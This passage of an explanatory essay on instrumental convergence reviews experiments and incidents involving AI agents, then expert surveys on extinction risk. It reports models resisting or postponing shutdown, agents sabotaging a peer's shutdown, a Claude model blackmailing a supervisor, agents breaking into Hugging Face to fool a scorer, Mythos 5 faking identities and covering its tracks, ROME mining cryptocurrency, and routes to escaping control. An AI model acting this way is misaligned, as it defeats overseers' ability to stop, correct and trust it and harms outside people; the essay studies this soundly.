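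Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models resisted because it was unclear which instruction to follow. In 2025 they repeated the experiment with three leading models and clearer wording. The resistance disappeared once the prompt explained that the way to accept shutdown was to keep asking for problems. It also disappeared when the prompt explained that the models were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them, although a survival drive should have made them resist more.

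Ambiguity therefore explains much of the original effect, but instrumental reasoning may still have played a part. A model that took "finish the problems" as its real instruction would have had an instrumental reason to get round the script, and a clearer prompt removes that reason by changing how the model interprets its task. The follow-up does rule out, at least for these three models, a drive to survive strong enough to override clear instructions.

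Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer catastrophic danger from the Palisade experiment. The models did no serious harm, the experiment used only one kind of task, the effect disappeared when other researchers gave clearer instructions, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown. The last point holds only for runs where the models were told to allow shutdown, because three models resisted nearly every time without that instruction. The other three reasons are sound, and later experiments have begun to address the narrow choice of task.

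Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, test models by cutting any recording of an agent at work at some point, inserting a request to stop, and seeing what the model does next. They used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks and 50 recorded sessions between real developers and coding agents. They tested seven models with six wordings of the request and ten insertion points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

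Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent in the developer sessions. Most models ignored far more requests in an earlier round of tests without the signature check, as the figures for Terminal-Bench 2 show. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the experimenters hid a forged request in a file or database that the model read while working, and the correct response was to keep working.

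| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a request, no check | Obeyed a forged request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

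Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could verify, which suggests it was being cautious about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seems obedient in the second column, also obeyed most of the forged requests. A high shutdown rate in a test without verification may therefore show only that a model is easy to fool.

Caution doesn't explain every case. By the reported rates, models confirmed that the request was genuine and still didn't comply in roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, about half a percent. In some cases, the stated reason was to submit finished work first. Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. A few cases were harmless mix-ups. In nearly a fifth of the developer-session responses counted as non-compliant, the model agreed to stop but used the "postpone" action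 to say so.

Instrumental reasoning predicts that an agent will try to finish its task, and a model that asks for another minute to submit its work is a very small-scale example. Such a model is still very different from one that would fight to stay on. Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in the prompt, not any the models might have acquired in training. Their method also can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to send the request.

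### Does reinforcement learning increase the tendency?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching outcomes, so if instrumental convergence is right, this stage of training is the most likely to produce an interest in survival and resources. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favour answers that people or other models preferred. Reinforcement learning came last and rewarded answers that passed automatic checks, for instance in mathematics and programming.

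They gave 16 saved copies the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deceiving overseers. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer contained this kind of instrumental reasoning.

| Stage of training | Share of answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
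| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The fall is better established than the rise. Between the first and last rows, 13 prompts stopped producing such answers and 3 started. Alparslan and colleagues report slightly different p-values in different places, but all are below 0.05. A larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, showed a similar fall, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent. The rise during reinforcement learning, from 38.2 to 46.1 percent, is a difference of six prompts. At step 200, a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of the answers, not much better than chance. Most of the increase over the first row happened before reinforcement learning began.

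The experimenters also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reasoning models often write more as training proceeds, so some later answers may have been cut off before the model wrote what it would do, which could explain part of the fall.

Even so, the result counts against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning means more instrumental reasoning. It is only weak evidence against that prediction for agents, because staying switched on or acquiring money wouldn't help a model solve short maths problems for reward. Training on tasks that last for days and involve budgets, servers and other people would be a much better test, but no published set of saved copies yet allows it.

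### Protecting other models

Some experiments find that agents resist shutdowns even when doing so has no apparent use to them. In one, by Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart and colleagues there and at Oxford, AI agents came across a mechanism that was going to shut down another agent they were working with. The experimenters had told the agents only to explore their surroundings, so that a shutdown would not interrupt any task. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that the agents sabotaged the mechanism in 38.3 percent of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs.

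The standard argument for self-preservation gives an agent no reason to protect a colleague that contributes nothing to its goal. The pattern of results also fits poorly with the idea that the agents intervened because they expected to be shut down next. According to etailment, sabotage became more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final, and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. An unrelated task stopped it almost completely, and presenting shutdown as routine greatly reduced it.

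These conditions would make a person feel more or less loyal to a colleague. The agents' words fit this comparison, since they spoke of murder, according to the headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026). Human writing is full of characters who refuse to let a companion die, and a model trained on that writing may imitate them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Yujin Potter and colleagues, had described similar behaviour in March 2026, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify that experiment as one that put the models under unusual pressure.

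Sabotage from misplaced loyalty can still do harm. If a company relies on one AI system to switch off another, it matters little whether the first refuses for strategic reasons or because it has started playing a role.

### Telling a motive from confusion or imitation

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes the resistance seen in experiments to goal-directed activity combined with tools and situational awareness, not to a survival instinct. This explanation fits some of the evidence but conflicts with the cases of loyalty. The same act can come from an instrumental motive, a misunderstood instruction or an imitated character. Experimenters can't tell which by watching the act alone, but they can often find out by changing one feature of the situation at a time.

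If the motive is instrumental, the behaviour should disappear when it stops being useful. It nearly did in *Instrumental Choices*, where making a permitted shortcut useless reduced its use from 17 runs to 1. If the cause is confusion, clearer instructions should remove the behaviour, as they did in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiments. But confusion poorly explains the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, because most of the agents that took one had already opened the rule against it.

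If a model's survival behaviour is imitation, it should depend on how much the situation resembles a story. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot which seems to want to survive is playing characters who want to survive, drawn from its training data. What it tries to preserve would then depend on the character's idea of itself, which might be only the copy running in the current conversation. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) offers some support. In a simulated world with too little energy for two agents, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials with the ordinary prompt and in 16.7 percent when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages are consistent with only six trials per prompt, which would mean five attacks against one. None of the other five models attacked under either prompt, and one of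 them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually shared its energy.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. As Thorstad recounts, a Claude 4 model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and meant to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail was useful to the model, but it was also the obvious way to continue the story. Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who ran the experiment, sorted a further set of runs by whether the model wrote that the situation was real or a test. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the events were real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that they were a test. If the model had merely been playing along with a story, one would expect more blackmail when it thought it was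 being tested. But the experimenters didn't assign these beliefs, so whatever led the model to one conclusion may also have affected whether it resorted to blackmail.

Habit is another possible explanation. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents that had come to accept each other's conclusions for reward kept doing so after being told the rewards had stopped, even when the experimenters deleted the instruction to maximise reward. This was an exploratory test of one model with 15 starting histories, but it gives reason not to infer a present motive from behaviour that was rewarded in the past.

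The motive affects what to expect from more capable systems. Confusion should become rarer as models understand instructions better. Imitation should depend on the training data and the setting, so developers may be able to reduce it by changing either. Instrumental behaviour should increase as agents find more ways to use it to achieve their goals, unless training gives them goals that conflict with it.

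### Beyond the tested range

Experiments like these can measure how often a model misbehaves in a given setting, and changing one condition at a time can identify causes. Rare behaviour is harder to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but a model that takes them 1.8 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of taking none in 168 independent runs. Over a million similar tasks, that model would take about 18,000 shortcuts.

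Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence about an agent that can recognise the test and has a reason to look safe. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.97 for Terminal-Bench 2, both before and after the shutdown exchange. For the developer sessions, it rose from 0.43 before the exchange to 0.79 after it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 transcripts out of 1,680 in which an agent clearly said it might be in a test, but an agent can suspect this without saying so.

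The agents could have gained only 500 cloud credits or a few more maths problems by misbehaving, and no plan available to them would have put them beyond human control. A low rate of misconduct today may therefore mean only that the agents had too little to gain, as with Bostrom's pi machine. Experimenters can give each new model longer tasks, better tools and more to gain from misconduct, but they can't rule out a threshold just beyond the range they have tested, like the network size at which Pan's simulated cars began to block the slip road.

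## What AI agents have done on real systems

In 2025 and 2026, several AI agents took actions on real systems that nobody had asked for, during training or testing. Unlike in the experiments, nobody had planned the opportunities for this behaviour. But the conditions were also uncontrolled, which makes the cause harder to determine.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an intruder had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions on its systems over a weekend. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and concluded that AI agents were responsible, but it didn't know which model they ran on. OpenAI then identified the agents as its own.

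OpenAI had been running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. But an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

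OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spend six days examining the agents' messages and records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found one another on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

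Many of these agents were trying to cheat the program that would score their work. Within hours they had worked out what their flags should be, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check, and they broke into Hugging Face's servers hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never used such a check, so the agents broke in because of a mistake in their world model and could have got full marks by just submitting their flags.

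Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, whereas Fortune (2026) and others had initially reported that they were looking for answers to the test. The researchers used AI models to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
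| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records, so the early reports were more incomplete than wrong.

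The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials are the most relevant to instrumental convergence, because such access helps with many tasks. Agents on the board had already taken over a machine rented by another company, which gave them more convenient internet access. One agent reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers.

The agents gave much less weight to their own survival. Some tried experiments that could end their run or ruin their score, so that other agents could learn from the results. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to go ahead. It reasoned that its own prospects were probably near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another refused a similar experiment because it thought the experiment had less than a 5 percent chance of helping and might carry a 20 percent risk of making it fail its task.

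This fits Bostrom's suggestion that an agent with many copies may care little about any one of them. But OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may be a simpler explanation. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* warns against reading loyalty or fear of death into such behaviour, but still calls it troubling that agents would accept their own termination to benefit the group.

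The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few acted on their scruples. One refused to join because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But in about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. This behaviour is much stronger evidence that a system can recognise a wrong and do it anyway than a chatbot's answer to a direct question is.

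### Fake identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a different case in the same month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had given agents hacking challenges on a simulated network and let them use the internet to download tools. To measure the models' full ability, it had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

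In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed the activity on 28 July, when their monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI then reviewed every run with automated scans and expert readers.

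Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of 44. The 21 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

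AISI believes that the agents did all this to complete the task. AISI's own mistakes contributed. A faulty prompt led the agent in some runs to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But in other runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI can't yet say when the agent knew that its targets were real. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, the deception is evidence that it can manipulate people, but much weaker evidence that it is willing to harm them.

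### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME is an agent for programming and other multi-step computer work. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, reports that during training ROME used some of the processors reserved for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection from the developers' servers to an outside computer. Its prompts included no instructions to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

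When firewall alerts appeared, the developers of ROME, an AI agent, at first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. The alerts recurred, so they compared the alert times with their training logs and found that the flagged traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. But they don't name a goal the mining served, or say how often ROME mined, how much it earned or what it wrote about its reasons. If ROME wanted money to buy more computing power, this would be a very clear case of an agent acquiring resources for itself. It might also have been trying out commands it had learned from text about hacked servers, with no plan for the proceeds. The published account doesn't give enough detail to tell which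 explanation is right.

### What the cases have in common with the argument

| Case | Access or resources sought as a means | Task pursued too hard | Faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes: credentials, servers, internet access | Yes | Partly: many tasks were impossible |
| AISI | To a lesser extent: accounts, other people's software | Yes | Partly: some prompts were wrong |
| ROME | Possibly, but the purpose is unknown | No: mining didn't help with the task | No sign of one |

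The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence of the three for the fourth premise, that most final goals give an agent reason to survive and acquire resources. It supports the part about resources, since hundreds of agents sought general-purpose access as a means to a good score. However, the premise is about most goals, and these agents all had nearly the same one. An agent instructed to break into a program is already looking for passwords and servers, so its behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that manages a hospital's appointments. ROME was doing ordinary programming work, so it would be a better test of the premise if anyone knew why it mined.

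Some experts think people worried by these incidents give the agents too much credit. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra of Columbia University says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, attributes the Hugging Face hack to negligence rather than to a super-capable AI.

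Misra may be right about the cause, but his point doesn't weaken the argument for existential risk, because the pi-computing machine also does harm by carrying out its instructions. Schneier (2026) aptly calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. OpenAI itself describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is fair, since their instructions were to use one particular flaw and nothing else.

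Guerrero-Saade's objection is stronger. If better security would have stopped the agents, the attack succeeded partly because people were careless, and it is a poor guide to what agents could do against a well-defended target.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees the same events as an early warning. In September 2026 he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. The July attack supports part of this forecast, since hundreds of agents divided up the work without any human telling them to. It gives less support to the claim that such a network would persist, because the agents still depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Many runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and the attack faded.

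### Agents that could sustain themselves

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers that dependence crucial. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, his report calls the agents that escaped control in the summer of 2026 "persistent". He is more worried about "sovereign" agents, which would obtain their own computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist attempts to shut them down.

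Hayum describes three ways an agent could become sovereign: someone could tell it to survive, it could receive a task so long or difficult that it never finishes, or it could conclude that staying in existence is the best way to carry out its mission. Only the third requires instrumental convergence, where the agent works out for itself that survival is useful, so an agent told to survive could be dangerous without it.

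People have already tried to build self-sustaining AI agents. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* cites Hayum's example of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose creators claimed to have an AI that could pay for its own existence, reproduce and develop without human help. Hayum notes that agents had limited abilities then, though they have improved considerably since.

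Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, describes in Gulf News how an agent might escape its developer's control. It could rent computing power from another company, where its developer could no longer unplug it. It might then hack more machines or find money to pay for them. None of the three cases above shows an agent doing this. ROME came closest by mining cryptocurrency, but its developers don't report that it spent anything or kept running outside their control.

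### Limits of incident evidence

The public learns about incidents mostly from the organisations responsible for them. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI set the dates and could remove information that wasn't already public. The questions left out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are two of the most important things to know for the argument about extinction. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Wijk and colleagues say they kept in mind while drafting that their report might discourage companies from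 inviting investigators in future, although they stand by their conclusions.

It is also hard to turn incidents into rates. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but hasn't published the exact number. If it launched 20,000, about 3.5 percent joined the attack, and if it launched 80,000, less than 1 percent did. Either rate suggests that misconduct was rare. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent took part, which suggests that almost any of these agents would join in once it had a reason to and other agents were involved. AISI gives a total for its test, but sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. However, far fewer people read agents' logs there.

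The agents' motives are the least certain part of the findings. The agents' records were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't have time to check its labels for the 100 agents in detail. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

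People can also blame AI for events it didn't cause. In November 2026, after a series of technical failures at US companies and the US aviation regulator, the Homeland Security Secretary said that an unnamed contact thought superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the evidence pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

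## What surveys show about who accepts the argument

Guerrero-Saade sees the incident as negligence, while Amodei sees it as an early warning. Surveys can show how common each attitude is among experts and which premises they dispute, but not whether those premises are true.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the largest and longest series of such surveys since 2016. It published the fourth edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

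In the most quoted question, AI Impacts asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. AI Impacts also asked two variants. Of the 1,489 people who answered any version, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance and about a quarter gave at least 25 percent.

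| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even odds of machines beating humans at every task by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

(The 2016 figure comes from a different question, about whether the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad".)

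The median doubled between the last two surveys, but opinion probably moved less. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1, 5 or 10, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few change their minds. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

These figures are easy to misreport. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI gives the researchers' median estimate as about a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all". But the survey question also covers permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. It includes every way AI might cause a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using it to design a virus, so someone could answer 10 percent and still reject the whole argument about indifferent agents.

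Other answers suggest that many respondents had such dangers in mind. Portfolio reports that 83 percent saw AI making false information easier to spread as a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

### What researchers think of Russell's version

AI Impacts has also asked respondents about the argument itself, showing them a passage by Stuart Russell. In it, Russell combines the premises about goals and about survival and resources with the problem of omitted attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later formalised.

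The first survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), included a question on whether this argument points at an important problem. In 2016, 39 percent of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, compared with 58 percent in 2022 and 54 percent in 2023. In both later surveys, 57 percent considered it harder or much harder than other problems in AI.

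Fewer respondents thought the problem urgent. In 2016, 63 percent said that working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and in 2022 about 40 percent said so. Someone can consistently think that the problem is real and hard but that engineers will solve it once they have the systems to work on. A respondent can therefore agree with Russell's passage without accepting the argument for extinction, which also depends on the solution failing or coming too late.

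### How wording and selection affect the numbers

In 2023, AI Impacts put different versions of the extinction question to different respondents. The general version had a median of 5 percent. A narrower version, about a catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10 percent. One person could not consistently hold both estimates, because every catastrophe in the narrower version also counts in the general one. Naming a cause probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to critics that four different wordings all gave medians of 5 or 10 percent. That is a fair defence against the charge that the result comes from one loaded question, but a twofold difference between wordings is still large.

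Wording matters much more for questions about dates. The 2024 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when people could automate every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098, although an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

The low response rate could also have skewed the results. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspects that many researchers who aren't worried about AI never opened the survey. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the 51 percent of respondents who gave that answer would correspond to about 34 percent of everyone invited. If they were three times as likely, the figure would be 26 percent. Such a large effect seems unlikely, since the invitations described a survey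 about progress in AI, and AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But AI Impacts could compare groups only by known characteristics, such as where people worked, and not by how worried they were.

The sample could also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. They might expect capable AI sooner, but it isn't clear whether they would fear it more.

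Selection is far stronger when people attend an event because of its subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may account for some of the difference.

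Lists of famous people's estimates have both problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that the people listed mean different things by "doom". The 46 percent listed for Paul Christiano was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

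Surveys that require a numerical estimate also obscure the view that nobody can give one. When the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts in 2026 about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60 to 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it.

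### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the reasons behind such differences. He asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with AI safety concepts, which objections to AI safety they shared, and how they reacted to its arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. The disagreement therefore starts with the argument's first premise, that people will build highly capable agents.

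Field also found that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) concludes that researchers are unworried because most haven't studied the question.

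That goes too far. The 21 percent is about 23 people, and people can know the idea without knowing the term, as anyone who has read Russell's passage does with instrumental convergence. The causal link between familiarity and concern could also run in either direction. Someone who finds the subject implausible has little reason to read about it, and people often learn the vocabulary from others who already accept the argument. Field's result does show that a typical expert's dismissal shouldn't count as a considered rejection of the fourth premise, although LeCun and Thorstad have considered the premise and reject it.

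The 3 percent in Intelligibberish's title comes from a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3 percent named existential risk when asked, in an open question, for their main concern about AI. Portfolio observes that this is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may still worry more about something more likely.

A smaller poll from October 2026 shows the same pattern. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher. But Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9 percent named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, 28.2 percent named economic and political effects, and fewer named misaligned systems.

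### Debates between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested whether discussion narrows these differences. In 2022 it ran a tournament that brought together both specialists in various risks and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. After several months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

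The following year, FRI set up a smaller debate. It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them work through their disagreement for about two months. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

FRI found little sign that the two groups had misunderstood each other, and their expectations for the next few years didn't differ much. The sceptics thought that AI would take longer to displace people, and that people would notice problems and respond in time. They also saw extinction as an extraordinary claim that needs more than conceptual argument. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous by default. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much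 closer together. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 percent.

FRI also asked both groups which events before 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. The groups mostly disagree about what would follow from such abilities, so even clear evidence of them would not resolve most of the dispute.

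Past forecasts don't settle whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by more. By spring 2026 the order had reversed on at least one measure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Results like these test people's judgement about the first premise, but provide little evidence about their judgement of what goals a capable system would have.

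### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the question into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives a probability for each. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them is valid. Separate probabilities can show where two people disagree, which a single number for extinction doesn't.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
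|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways (more than $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 14% |
| This scales to the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
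| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 to 15 points would make the product about 15 percent, while lowering them by the same amounts would make it a little over 1 percent. Few people can tell whether they are 40 or 55 percent confident in something, so the method can't give a precise answer.

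Another objection is to multiplying the probabilities at all, which Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and put his chance at about 2 percent, but Trump won. The usual mistake is to estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose three steps each have an even chance, but all three happen if advanced AI is hard to control and none happens otherwise. The true chance of all three is 50 percent, but multiplying three halves gives 12.5 percent. In Carlsmith's list, control has already failed badly in a world where AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, so the fifth premise deserves a higher probability there than in an ordinary year. The product also omits catastrophes that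 arrive by another route or after 2070.

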